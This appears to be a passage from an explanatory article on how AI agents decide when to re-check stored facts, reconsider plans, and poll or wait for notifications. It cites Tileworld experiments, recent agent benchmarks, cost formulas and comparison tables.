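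Wang and colleagues built a gate that selects checks in this way and tested it on 640 simulated cases, many of which had changed since the agent stored its information. Harmful outcomes occurred in 69 percent of runs without checks, 28 percent when the agent checked everything it could, and 7 percent with the gate. Checks cost 38 percent less with the gate than when the agent checked everything, and about the same share of tasks succeeded. But the gate was safer partly because it let the agent go ahead less often, in 44 percent of cases compared with 63 percent. The cases included unreliable checks and facts that no check could confirm, which may explain why checking everything prevented less harm.

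### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

After an agent sees a change, it must still decide whether to reconsider its plan. Researchers studied this question long before language models. Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) presented a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear, and used it to test a strategy for deciding when further reasoning is worthwhile. Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) then compared two policies in several kinds of environment. A *bold* agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, and a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

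In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) added an adaptive agent that reconsiders only when it estimates that thinking is worth more than acting. They used a simpler Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent earns points by reaching holes on a 20-by-20 grid. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted for 240 to 960. Each run had 15,000 steps, and they ran 25 trials. They varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps.

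Let d be the distance to the hole the agent is heading for, D the average distance to a point on the grid, and h the estimated number of new holes since it last reconsidered. The adaptive agent reconsiders roughly when

d > D / h.

If the hole is 8 steps away and the average distance is 10, the agent carries on after one new hole appears, because 8 is less than 10. After two new holes, it reconsiders, because 8 is more than 5, the average distance divided by two.

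When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored highest at every world speed. The bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, but the cautious agent did better once the speed exceeded about 28. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

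The adaptive agent also reconsidered earlier in its plans when planning took longer, even though each reconsideration then took more time. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more changes can occur while the agent is planning. The same is true when a language model reasons for longer.

The agents could see the whole grid without effort, so these results cover the effort of thinking again but not the effort of checking for changes. The adaptive agent also knew how often holes appeared, which an agent in an office would have to estimate. The holes came and went at random, so a change was never evidence of what anybody wanted.

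*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) extends this work with a mathematical model of what to do once part of a plan has failed. Measuring the damage before choosing between a repair and a new plan is worthwhile only if the result could change the choice. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before it, a single failed step forces the agent to re-examine 5.5 steps on average, including the failed one, compared with only one if the steps are independent. Checking a shared assumption early in a long chain can therefore save a lot of later work.

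In the same model, when making a new plan takes no resources, the only reason to keep an old one is that other people or agents rely on it. An agent that reconsiders after every small change may improve its plan slightly each time but disrupt colleagues who had arranged their work around the previous one. Tewari checked the mathematics with numerical tests but did not test the model on working agents.

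### What remains after the last check

Checking again always leaves a gap between the check and the action, because the result takes time to reach the agent's program and the action takes time to reach the record. Only an atomic operation, such as a conditional write, eliminates this gap. Without one, if a company's agents make 10,000 writes a day, each with a 0.1-second gap, and each record has two relevant changes an hour, about four writes a week will rely on stale information.

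A slow check can bring back the delay it was meant to remove. Suppose a model rereads ten records one after another and spends nine seconds on each. By the time it has the tenth result, the first is 81 seconds old. Ordinary code could read all ten together just before the action and compare them with the values the model used.

### Polling and notification

An agent may also rely on the same fact for hours, for instance when it answers customers' questions about a price. It can *poll* (check at regular intervals) or have another program notify it when the price changes.

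If it polls every p hours, a change goes unnoticed for p/2 hours on average. Let ℓ be the loss per hour while the agent uses an outdated price. As long as changes are much rarer than checks, the total cost per hour is about

c/p + rℓp/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest when

p = √(2c/(rℓ)).

If each check costs $0.02, with two price changes an hour and a loss of $60 an hour, the best interval is about 66 seconds. If the price changes four times as often, the agent should check twice as often.

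The cost of each check may rise if a language model does the polling. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, point out that every check adds text to the transcript, which the model has to process again at the next check. If each earlier check adds k to the cost of a new one, n checks cost

nc + k · n(n − 1)/2,

so over a long wait, doubling the number of checks can nearly quadruple the cost. Their company's system lets an agent stop running and wakes it when a relevant event occurs. They simulated several ways of waiting for a job to finish, using one small model. The table shows the average number of tokens used per task.

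| Way of waiting | 10-minute job | 1-hour job | 24-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model polls every 15 minutes and keeps its history | 273 | 925 | 152,025 |
| Model polls every 15 minutes and sees only the current status | 198 | 626 | 11,881 |
| Simple script watches the job and calls the model once | 203 | 204 | 212 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 923 |

By their formula, the board should become cheaper than polling after 30 minutes, but in the simulation the costs became equal only after about an hour. A simple script was much cheaper than the board throughout. The board may still be useful when an agent has to describe what it is waiting for in ordinary language, which a simple script can't interpret.

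*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared polling by a model with polling by ordinary code. It has 100 tasks on simulated websites, such as applying for a job when a suitable one appears. In one version, the agent could only sleep for a chosen time and look again. In the other, a program compared the page's text with an earlier copy once a second and called a model only when something new appeared. The results below are for GPT-5.4.

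| | Sleep, up to 10 minutes | Watcher, up to 10 minutes | Sleep, up to 40 minutes | Watcher, up to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42.3 seconds | 51.7 seconds | 38.9 seconds | 54.8 seconds |

The watcher made the agent slightly slower to react but far cheaper. On the 10-minute tasks that required the agent to act, such as by opening messages to find an attachment, the watcher scored 50 percent, compared with 60 percent for sleeping, probably in part because it monitors only the open page.

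Code can also poll less often when a change is unlikely. In tests on smart-home devices, *RASC* (2026) cut polls by 44 to 89 percent by adapting their timing. The system aimed to detect 90 percent of events within the time limit, whereas polling at fixed intervals detects all of them in time. The savings may be smaller for people's edits, which are less predictable than a motorised door that takes about the same time to close each time.

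Notifications can fail too. If an agent reads a price at 10:00, a colleague changes it at 10:01, and the agent asks for notifications at 10:02, it will never be notified of that change. The agent should ask for notifications before reading the price. Hunt and colleagues handle this by having a supervising agent check for earlier events whenever another agent starts waiting. In their simulation, the supervising agent also matched events to waiting tasks, and it missed 9 of 250 events. A waiting agent can't tell a missed notification from no change, so an occasional poll is a useful backup. Even a reliable notification takes time to arrive, so the agent still needs to check before an important action.

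### When checking gets in the way

Some developers now warn agents against needless polling. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a tool description that tells the agent not to poll for work that will wake it when finished. It adds that checking every 60 seconds during an eight-minute job "burns the cache 8 times". The cache is the stored part of the conversation that the model reuses at each step.

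Checking often can also make an agent give up. In the 40-minute SentinelBench tasks, most of the sleeping agent's failures came from stopping too early. In the shorter tests, it sometimes stopped even though it had recognised that the event hadn't happened yet.

False alarms cause further delays. If a check wrongly reports a relevant change 2 percent of the time, an agent that checks before each of 50 actions has a 64 percent chance of at least one needless stop. Each stop may require another round of reasoning or a question to a colleague, so the cost c in the rule should include the expected cost of false alarms. If a needless stop costs $5, a 2 percent false-alarm rate adds $0.10 to every check, which raises the cost of the $0.02 check to $0.12. That is still well worth paying before the $200 payment.
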